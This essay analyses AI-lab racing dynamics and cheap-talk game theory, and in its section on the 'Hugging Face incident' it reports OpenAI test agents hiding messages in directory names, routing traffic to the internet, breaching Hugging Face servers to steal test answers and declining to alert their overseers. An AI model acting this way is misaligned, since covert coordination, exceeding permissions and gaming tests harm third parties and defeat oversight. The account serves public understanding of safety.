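# Could public candour by AI labs and safety researchers slow the race to superintelligence?

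## What is the race, and what would candour consist of?

The AI race is a competition among a small number of companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI models first. It leads toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. During 2026, many people at the leading companies, including several chief executives, said publicly that the race was moving faster than was safe and that no company could slow down alone. It is unclear what these statements achieve. Candour here means that developers and their researchers publicly and truthfully disclose one or more of four things: their beliefs about risk, their conditional intentions, their models' capabilities and their own conduct.

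### Who is racing, and for what

The American companies in the race are the frontier labs, which build the most capable models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Nobody is far ahead in the race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the gap between American frontier companies is seldom longer than a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The American lead over China in computing power is much larger, at about nine to one according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026).

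According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Chinese models are so close to American ones because their developers smuggle chips, use American computing power through foreign data centres, and train their models on the output of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic accused the three companies just named of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic competes with these firms and favours export controls against them, so it is not a neutral source. If it is right, though, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and slowing the American labs would somewhat slow the Chinese ones too.

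The American and Chinese governments have their own stakes in the result. President Trump met technology executives at the White House in late September 2026, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised his terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Yet earlier that summer his administration had been holding models back. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Washington is competing in the race, but it also restrains the labs when it chooses. Beijing's role is harder to determine from American sources, which mostly treat the Chinese labs as extensions of the state.

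The companies are competing partly for money and partly for influence. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, pointed out that the stock market discourages slowing down even when an executive sincerely wants to. On influence, Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers, and that this works better when the company is ahead. He also concedes that a company in the lead speeds up everybody else.

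Governments expect AI to bring growth and national power, and they fear that the other side will get more of both. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern it. It regards the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. This is a rival's description of Chinese aims, and Chinese officials would presumably describe American aims at least as harshly. These motives can drive a race even if the leader doesn't win everything, as long as each side thinks second place is clearly worse.

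### Why speed might be dangerous

The US government has adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), but the race is about superintelligence in the older, narrower sense. No lab has announced that it has such a system. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, described something close to this in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies. Zhao wrote that the labs are very close to AI that can exceed the best people "on almost every metric of intelligence".

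The signatories worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then build better ones. AI can do more or less of this work. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, which is far short of a model deciding what to build and then building it. But in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He proposed pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. Labs would keep training models but take longer over each step, and outsiders would confirm that they had used the extra time.

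The argument that speed raises risk has two parts. First, safety work takes time, because researchers must study a model, find out how it goes wrong, try a remedy and check that it still works when the model has more freedom or ability. If a much stronger model arrives before they finish, their findings describe an older system. Recursive self-improvement would leave them less time, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raised the possibility that automated AI development would accelerate improvement in catastrophic capabilities. Second, researchers and computers assigned to safety are not making the next model better, so a lab that puts less into safety can gain on its rivals. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), wrote that competitive pressure by default rewards whoever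 will "move fastest and accept the most risk".

People disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to show the failures that matter, and studying them for that purpose was like doing human psychology on bacteria. He believes that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that getting the risk very low would take many years. The American lead over China is roughly a year, so American labs might just get the time they need by using up that lead if Amodei is right, but certainly not if Lifland is.

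### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the alarm among insiders goes back to one episode. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on difficult cybersecurity tests. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems drawn from real software flaws. In each, an agent has to turn a reported weakness into a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

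They did neither. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's own report. By May, agents running on an unreleased research model had found that they could leave files for one another on an internal server that distributed software packages, and they used it as a message board. They also found a way to make the server pass their requests to the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. A security response on 5 July happened to wipe the board, but by 8 July agents had rebuilt it, encoding their messages in directory names.

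Agents that were stuck on their tasks then tried to steal the test answers from outside companies, above all Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Willison (2026) described this sequence the next day in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

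Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then investigated from outside with a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety group. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did, according to *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026). The investigators, however, had six days and saw only a small part of the episode, and the AI agents they relied on to read the records sometimes missed evidence or got things confidently wrong.

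The damage was small, but people were frightened by what more capable agents might do. Amodei reasoned that if the agents' ability grew and they still disregarded their instructions as much as they had here, within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He offered this as a worry rather than a calculation, and it depends on the labs failing to correct the behaviour in the meantime. There were reasons to doubt that they would correct it by default. OpenAI found that its training had in some cases rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned methods, and Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep whom Muncaster quoted, rejected talk of AI gone rogue because people had designed the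 experiment, lowered the guardrails and carried on after the warning signs. This seems right, but it isn't very comforting, because it moves the worry from the models to the company running the test, which had its alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

### Four kinds of candour

OpenAI's account of these events is an example of candour about conduct, meaning openness about what tests a lab ran, what precautions it took and what went wrong. The company wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also keeps a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, where it calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models.

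Candour about capabilities means saying how good a lab's models are, including those it has not released. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The figure of 80% for code written by Claude is another example. An outsider could not have worked out either fact from the products on sale.

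People can also be candid about their beliefs about risk, which they can publish without revealing anything about a particular model. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning. *Pacing the Frontier* opens more mildly, with the statement that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that this was a polite way to describe a disagreement between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and experts who put it above 90%. Mowshowitz defended the mild wording as necessary to get so many people to sign. Both may be right, and their exchange shows that a statement can be true without being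 very candid.

Finally, there are conditional intentions, such as "we would slow down if the others did". Clear examples are hard to find. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but that condition depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, not its rivals' actions. When OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement, it said that the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the tools to do so. Neither statement specifies what a competitor would have to do or what it would get in return. Martin, an outside observer, thought it apparent that neither company would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. If Martin is right, the labs have conditional intentions but have mostly left others to infer them.

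These disclosures can have different effects, as they did in 2026. The news about Mythos pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for new models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face disclosures. The effects on rivals are likely to differ too. A warning about extinction may change how bad a competitor thinks the race is, while a conditional promise may change what it expects the others to do. News of a strong unreleased model shows it how far behind it is, which could make it give up or hurry.

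### A few terms from game theory

Saying which of these effects would slow a race is easier with some terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

Suppose a village has two bakeries, and each owner must decide whether to open on Sundays. The owners are the players. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number for how much that player values the outcome overall, including takings, tiredness and the lost day with the children. If both stay closed, they sell the same bread on the other six days and get a day's rest, worth 3 to each. If one opens alone, it takes customers from the other and gets 4, while the closed bakery gets 1. If both open, they split the Sunday trade, lose their rest and get 2 each. In each cell below, the first bakery's payoff comes first.

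| | Second bakery closes | Second bakery opens |
|---|---|---|
| **First bakery closes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First bakery opens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other bakery closes, the first owner gets 4 by opening and 3 by closing. If the other opens, the first owner gets 2 by opening and 1 by closing. Opening is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The second owner faces the same numbers, so both open and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both stayed closed.

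That result is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An owner who closed while the other stayed open would drop from 2 to 1. Both closing is not an equilibrium, because either owner could then open and move from 3 to 4.

A game can have an equilibrium without any dominant strategy. Suppose the owners valued their Sundays more, so that opening alone was worth 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stayed the same. Each owner would then want to close if the other closed and open if the other opened, so both closing and both opening would be equilibria. Axios and Martin call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, which is the game in the table. With the altered payoffs, the bakers are in an assurance game, and if one owner could convincingly promise to close on Sunday, both would take the day off.

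## Is the race a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma?

A coordination problem in the strict sense is a game with more than one stable outcome, in which the players' beliefs about each other decide which one they reach. The bakers who value their Sundays more face this kind of problem. Beliefs make no difference to the bakers in the original table, because each would open even if he knew the other would close.

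In ordinary speech, a "coordination problem" is any bad situation that people can only escape together, which includes the prisoner's dilemma. The strict sense matters here because a lab that tells its rivals it would rather slow down is offering them reassurance. Reassurance can change the behaviour of a rival that races only because it fears falling behind, but not of one that would race anyway.

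### A model with two labs

Suppose two labs can each race or pace. The prize, worth V, is the profits, influence and anything else a lab hopes to get from superintelligence. If both labs do the same thing, each can expect half of the prize, but if only one races, that lab gets all of it. A catastrophe would destroy the prize, and each lab would lose a further L, no matter whose AI caused it. The chance of a catastrophe is q0 if neither lab races, q1 if one does and q2 if both do.

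| The lab | Its rival | The lab's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| paces | paces | (V/2)(1 − q0) − L × q0 |
| races | paces | V(1 − q1) − L × q1 |
| paces | races | −L × q1 |
| races | races | (V/2)(1 − q2) − L × q2 |

Each payoff is the lab's share of the prize times the chance that nothing goes wrong, minus L times the chance that something does. A lab that paces alone gets no prize but runs the same risk as the lab that races.

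Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 2% if both labs pace themselves and 20% if both race. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Whether the race is a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma then depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much danger a single racing lab creates.

| L | q1 | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Game |
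|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 47 | 64 | −18 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 500 | 18% | 39 | −8 | −90 | −60 | Assurance game |
| 450 | 10% | 40 | 45 | −45 | −50 | Chicken |

When L is 100, a catastrophe destroys the prize and causes the lab a further loss equal to the prize's value. If the rival paces, the lab gets 64 by racing and 47 by pacing. If the rival races, the lab gets 20 by racing and −18 by pacing. Racing gives the higher payoff in both cases, so both labs race and get 20 each, although they would get 47 each if both paced. If one lab proved that it would pace, the other would still race, and its payoff would rise from 20 to 64.

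### When a catastrophe costs much more than the prize

People who think the catastrophe could include their own deaths may put the loss from it at 500. A lab that races while its rival paces then raises its expected prize by 33, but it also raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 18%, an expected loss of 80, so it does better to pace. If the rival is already racing, most of the danger exists whatever the lab does. Joining in adds two percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 10, and raises the lab's expected prize by 40. Each lab therefore does best by matching its rival, which makes both pacing and both racing stable outcomes. Each lab gets 39 if both pace and −60 if both race.

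The lab should pace if it thinks the probability that its rival will pace, p, is above about 39%. If the rival paces, the lab is better off by 47 for having paced too (39 instead of −8). If the rival races, the lab is worse off by 30 for having paced (−90 instead of −60). Pacing is therefore the better choice when 47p is greater than 30(1 − p), which means that p must be above 30/77. The lab should pace even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to race than to pace.

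The threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse, from 69% confidence in the rival lab at L = 300 to only 14% at L = 1,000. Fear of the technology can therefore make up for some distrust of the other lab. With these risks, racing is the dominant strategy when L is below about 206, and the labs are in an assurance game from there up to 2,000. Above 2,000, a lab would pace even if it knew that its rival was racing, because the expected loss from two extra percentage points of risk would exceed half the value of the prize.

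### How much danger one racer creates

In the assurance game, the first lab to race adds most of the risk. If instead the first racer creates a 10% risk and the second raises it to 20%, and L is 450, the labs are playing chicken. Each lab does better by racing if its rival paces (45 versus 40) and by pacing if its rival races (−45 versus −50). Chicken also has two stable outcomes, but in each of them one lab races while the other paces, and each lab wants to be the one that races. A candid promise to pace therefore encourages the rival to race, and a lab does better by convincing everyone that it will never slow down.

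The dividing line between an assurance game and chicken is the midpoint between q0 and q2, which is 11% when they are 2% and 20%. If a single racer raises the risk above the midpoint, some values of L produce an assurance game and none produce chicken; if the risk stays below it, the reverse is true. So for an assurance game, the loss from catastrophe must be large enough, and a single racer must account for more than half of the danger that racing adds.

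There is a good argument that one firm racing is enough to create the full danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh assume that danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. On that assumption, a second firm that is level with the leader or behind it adds no danger. The same follows if the first superintelligence permanently determines the outcome, since only the winner's mistakes would then matter.

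But the accidents of 2026 did not look much like that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had models that hacked real systems during tests, and each accident could have happened without the other labs. If every lab runs its own independent risk of causing a catastrophe, the second racer adds almost as much danger as the first, and the race is only just an assurance game. If labs also take less care when a rival is close behind, two racers could be more than twice as dangerous as one, and the game would become chicken. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, assumes that one country's acceleration produces all of the shared risk, but lists this among the assumptions that could change the game if false. For a race among labs, the amount of danger a second racer adds is probably the least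 examined number in the dispute.

### When the labs can answer each other

So far each lab has chosen once, but real labs can speed up or slow down at any time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and this is the only loss in the model, so the firms give no weight to harm to anyone else.

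The firms may still hold back. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual risks. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between these values both are equilibria, and the firms have a coordination problem in the strict sense. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it is wider when each firm's capability does more harm to the other's profits.

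In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the band runs from 0.5 to 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace. But if the leader slows to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing when each expects the other to race.

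In this model, faster safety research, greater risk and more patient owners all make pacing easier to sustain. The need for patient owners is awkward for companies that have just sold shares to the public or are about to. The model also assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing, and the authors find that pacing is harder to sustain when progress inside the firms stays hidden for a time.

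### Labs that honestly disagree

The examples so far give both labs the same payoffs. Real labs disagree about the danger, and this can ruin an agreement that both would keep if they shared the more worried lab's view.

Suppose a bold lab has the payoffs for L = 100 and a cautious lab has those for L = 500. The bold lab races whatever its rival does. The cautious lab would prefer to pace if its rival did too, but it knows the bold lab won't, so it also races. The bold lab gets 20 and the cautious lab gets −60. Neither has misunderstood the other or lied, and publishing everything they believed would only confirm that they were right to race. Candour could even increase the risk slightly. If the cautious lab had previously thought its rival had a 50% chance of pacing, it would have paced. Once the bold lab speaks frankly, the cautious lab races too, and the risk rises from 18% to 20%.

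The bold lab also faces a prisoner's dilemma if the labs agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree on how likely it is. If both set L at 500 but the bold lab believes each risk is a fifth as large, its payoffs are about 48 if both pace, 78 if it races alone, −18 if it paces alone and 28 if both race. These are nearly the same numbers as before. Experts' estimates of the danger differ so widely that a fivefold gap between two labs would not be surprising.

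Talk might remove the disagreement if the bold lab has not seen something that the cautious lab has, such as an alarming test result. If both have seen the same results and judge them differently, another statement of concern is unlikely to help. Persuading the bold lab a little would not be enough either. It would not pace under any circumstances unless its estimate of L rose from 100 to above 206, and even at 250 it would still need to be 83% sure that its rival would pace too.

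Two labs may both be cautious while each suspects the other of being bold. If each puts the chance that the other is bold above 61%, both race, even though they want the same thing and either would slow down if it knew the other was cautious. In this case, candour about their beliefs could do real good, provided each lab believed the other.

### More than two labs

Coordination gets harder with more labs, because one holdout may be enough to keep the race going. A lab deciding whether to pace has to consider whether all of its rivals will, and it can be fairly sure of each one while doubting that they all will. If each of the eight American and Chinese companies named earlier still needed 39% confidence that nobody else was racing, and its seven rivals decided independently, it would have to be about 87% sure that each rival would pace.

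The temptation to break away also grows with the number of labs. Eight labs that pace together each expect an eighth of the prize, while a lab that breaks away still hopes for all of it. In the example, this means a lab would want to join seven pacing rivals only if it put the loss from catastrophe above about 436, up from about 206. Some labs that would keep an agreement with one competitor would break the same agreement with seven.

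A holdout matters less if it is far behind. If the danger comes from the most capable models, the leaders can let a trailing company keep racing until it nearly catches up, which gives them about as much time as their lead. By Amodei's figures, that is six to twelve months at most against the Chinese labs. Against another American lab it is almost no time, so the few companies at the very front are the ones that need to be confident the others will slow down too.

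### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Commentators mostly assume that racing is the best choice whatever the others do. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market and a record one-third of the country's wealth depend on hopes for AI, which gives an idea of the prize. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations added that AI stocks fell in the week when the chief executives called for restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a formal treatment, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

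This view is strongest on the question of who bears the losses. A company can lose only what it owns, and a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who own none of its shares. For an investor, L might be close to 100 or even lower, however bad the catastrophe is for the world. Investors can also spread their money across several labs and sell when they like. An executive who privately fears for the human race still works for investors, whose payoffs resemble the top row of the table.

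Others add that the side that comes second cannot recover. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher who disagrees, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a side a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so any agreement would collapse as soon as somebody saw a chance to break out. Hunter Ash contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build and keep as a deterrent without using them. Ash wrote that, on the safety community's own view, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action, so a side that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

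The forum post answers this with a model much like the one above. Building nothing is worth zero, winning is worth W, and losing is worth −W. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer doom, which is worth −D. If one side holds back, the other does better by racing only while the chance of doom is below W/(W + D). If doom is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50%, which is Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game. The value of losing does not appear in the formula because a side that expects its rival to hold back is not worried about losing to it.

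This seems to me too quick a dismissal of Ash.

How bad losing is affects how much trust the labs need, but not which game they are in. Suppose that pacing alone in the L = 500 example left a lab 150 worse off instead of 90. The lab would still want to pace if its rival did, but it would have to be 66% sure that its rival would pace, instead of 39%.

### The case for an assurance game

Martin's account of the labs fits an assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma he names. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI each want assurance from the other, but in a prisoner's dilemma a lab that received it would race anyway. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which fits either game, since slowing alone is the worst outcome for a lab in both.

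Amodei comes closer to describing an assurance game. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with ongoing, employee-like access) whatever its rivals did. He wrote that limiting the rate of progress would need coordination across the industry, which would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. A lab with the L = 500 payoffs would say this, but a lab with the L = 100 payoffs might too, since it would also like its rivals to slow down.

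Leaders' stated beliefs offer some support for seeing the race as a coordination problem. According to the forum post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind probably non-negligible. Whether 10% is enough to make the race a coordination problem depends on how much worse they think a catastrophe would be than losing the prize, and these statements don't settle that.

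Several writers on rivalry between states also conclude that the race can be a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma only when a state expects to gain more from accelerating alone than it would lose from the shared danger, and a coordination game otherwise. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence powerful enough to be worth racing for must also think it powerful enough to be disastrous if it escapes control. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and a side that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the other side will do the same is above one in nine.

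In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing: 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might not bring dominance. They also lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. Racing is then no longer strictly dominant, but only because racing alone ties with mutual restraint, and a slightly more optimistic view of winning would bring the dilemma back. They argue more convincingly that a side that starts racing persuades its opponent that it has to race too, so believing in a race can create one.

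### The case that restraint needs no agreement

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described three possible versions of the race well before the labs' leaders called for a slowdown. In her arms race, building costs 1 and whoever builds alone takes 10 from the other, so everyone builds. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so nobody sensible builds. Her "safety-or-suicide race" falls between the two, with a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, holding back alone −10, both building −6 each, and neither building 0. Each player therefore does best by doing what the other does. With her payoffs, this holds for any chance of destruction between 45% and 90%, though she warned that the numbers were made up.

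Above that range, restraint is in each lab's own interest. Grace compared it to not eating sand, which the whole world manages without a treaty because hardly anybody wants to eat it. The same thing happens in the two-lab model if one racer creates a 90% risk and two create 92%. A lab with L = 500 then paces even against a racer, because −450 is better than −456. People who put the danger this high need only convince the labs of it, even if the labs don't trust each other. Publishing the evidence honestly could be enough on its own if the evidence were convincing enough. So far the people running the labs have seen a good deal of evidence and have not concluded that the danger is this high.

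Grace also found a case for restraint at much lower risk. In one version of her model, AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half the value of a lab's safety work carries over to the rival. The lab's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because losing to a rival that has become safer is better than winning with an unsafe system. This result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace did not think her models were very good. But it shows that falling behind need not be as bad as it is in the simpler tables.

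### Labs that would rather race

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that the labs would prefer a world in which everybody paced, which they might not. Game theorists call it Deadlock when both players prefer racing together to pacing together, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms face a Deadlock when the hazard is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a Deadlock within each round, in which two players who develop AI unsafely get 2 each and two who develop it safely get 1 each. Only the risk that builds up over the whole race turns this into a dilemma. Two players who are always safe finish with 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so racing leaves both worse off once the chance of disaster passes about 13%.

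The two-lab model rules out Deadlock by assuming that the prize is worth just as much if it arrives later. That is a strong assumption for a technology that might cure diseases. Amodei began his essay on pacing by recalling that his father died of an illness for which a cure came a few years later. At L = 100 and the risks used above, delay would have to reduce the prize's value by more than half before both labs preferred to race. If the risks were a tenth as large, a loss of 6% would be enough. An executive who believed that the risks were that low and the loss from delay that large would race even if assured that the other lab would slow down, and would not want an agreement for both to slow down.

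These situations look alike from outside because labs race in a prisoner's dilemma, in an assurance game when they distrust each other, and in a Deadlock because they want to. Telling them apart requires knowing what a lab would do if it were sure that its rivals were pacing themselves, and no lab has been in that position so far.

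## Can a statement of intent change what rivals do?

A lab's chief executive could announce that the company will slow down if its competitors do. Game theorists call such an announcement cheap talk, because the lab gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. A rival that hears it has to judge whether a lab with no intention of slowing down would have said the same thing.

### How much talk can convey

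Talk can be informative even among people who lie whenever it benefits them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. If the applicant would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she tells the truth, and the employer can believe her without checking. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she claims high ability either way and the employer learns nothing. In general, according to the survey *Signaling Games* (2007), cheap talk conveys nothing if every type of speaker wants the same response from the listener.

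Rivals' interests often conflict only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can be truthful, but only in broad terms. Suppose a lab has privately measured the danger of its newest model on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. Its rival will take as much care as it thinks the danger warrants, and the lab would like the rival to take 10 points more. The lab cannot credibly report an exact figure, because it would add 10 to the true one, the rival would learn to subtract 10, and the lab would then add 20.

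The lab can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. A rival that hears "below" expects a danger of 15, and one that hears "above" expects 65. If the true figure is 30, the lab wants its rival to act as if it were 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so the lab doesn't mind which it says. If the true figure is lower, the lab prefers the rival to act on 15, and if it is higher, on 65, so the lab does best by telling the truth. If it wanted to exaggerate by less, it could use more than two categories, but if it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, it could convey nothing.

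Vincent Crawford described the speaker's messages in this result as having "a kind of intentional vagueness" in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998). This makes the labs' vague public statements look a little better. When OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI, it may have said about as much as one competitor can credibly tell another. But some labs may have so much to gain from exaggerating that rivals can learn little from even a vague warning. The bold lab in the earlier example, which races whatever its rival does, gets 64 instead of 20 if it can frighten the rival into pacing.

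Listeners could also ignore talk altogether. Speakers would then have no reason to make their words mean anything, so listeners would be right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it always exists. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people behave this way when they have no reason to lie to each other. People who share a language start from the literal meaning of a remark and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

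### Promises that a believed speaker would keep

For statements about what the speaker plans to do, Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to do what it said when the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed when it is true but not when it is false. If a woman hoping to have dinner with a colleague tells him which restaurant she is driving to, her message passes both tests. If he believes her, he will go there, so she wants to go there too, and she would gain nothing by sending him anywhere else.

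The promise "We will pace" fails the first test in a prisoner's dilemma, because if the rival believed the bold lab and paced, the bold lab would get 64 by breaking its word and only 47 by keeping it. The cautious lab, whose loss from catastrophe is 500, is in an assurance game. If the rival believed its promise and paced, the cautious lab would get 39 by keeping its word and −8 by breaking it, so its promise is self-committing.

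In a game of chicken, both labs may announce that they will race, in which case neither learns which will give way. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied a similar case in which several firms want to enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk helps them sort out who enters, but not completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

### Aumann's objection

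The cautious lab's promise still has to pass the second test. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that promises of this kind fail it, and that talk is therefore useless in many assurance games. In his example, which Farrell and Rabin retell as a hunt, two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who hunts rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits.

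Two hunters who agree to hunt the stag would each want to keep the agreement if sure that the other would. Aumann nevertheless concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". A hunter who means to keep it wants the other to go after the stag (9 instead of 0), but so does a hunter who means to chase rabbits (8 instead of 7). Both would therefore propose the agreement, so a hunter who had doubts beforehand should have the same doubts afterwards. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) gives the listener's reaction as "He would say that anyway." Since the stag is worth hunting only if the other hunter is at least 87.5% likely to turn up, fairly small doubts are enough to send both after rabbits.

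The cautious labs have the same problem. A lab that plans to race gets −8 if its rival paces and −60 if its rival races, so it too wants its rival to pace. It can say "we will slow if you do" as readily as a lab that means it. The condition doesn't help distinguish the two, because both want their rival to meet it.

### Why a cautious lab might mean what it says

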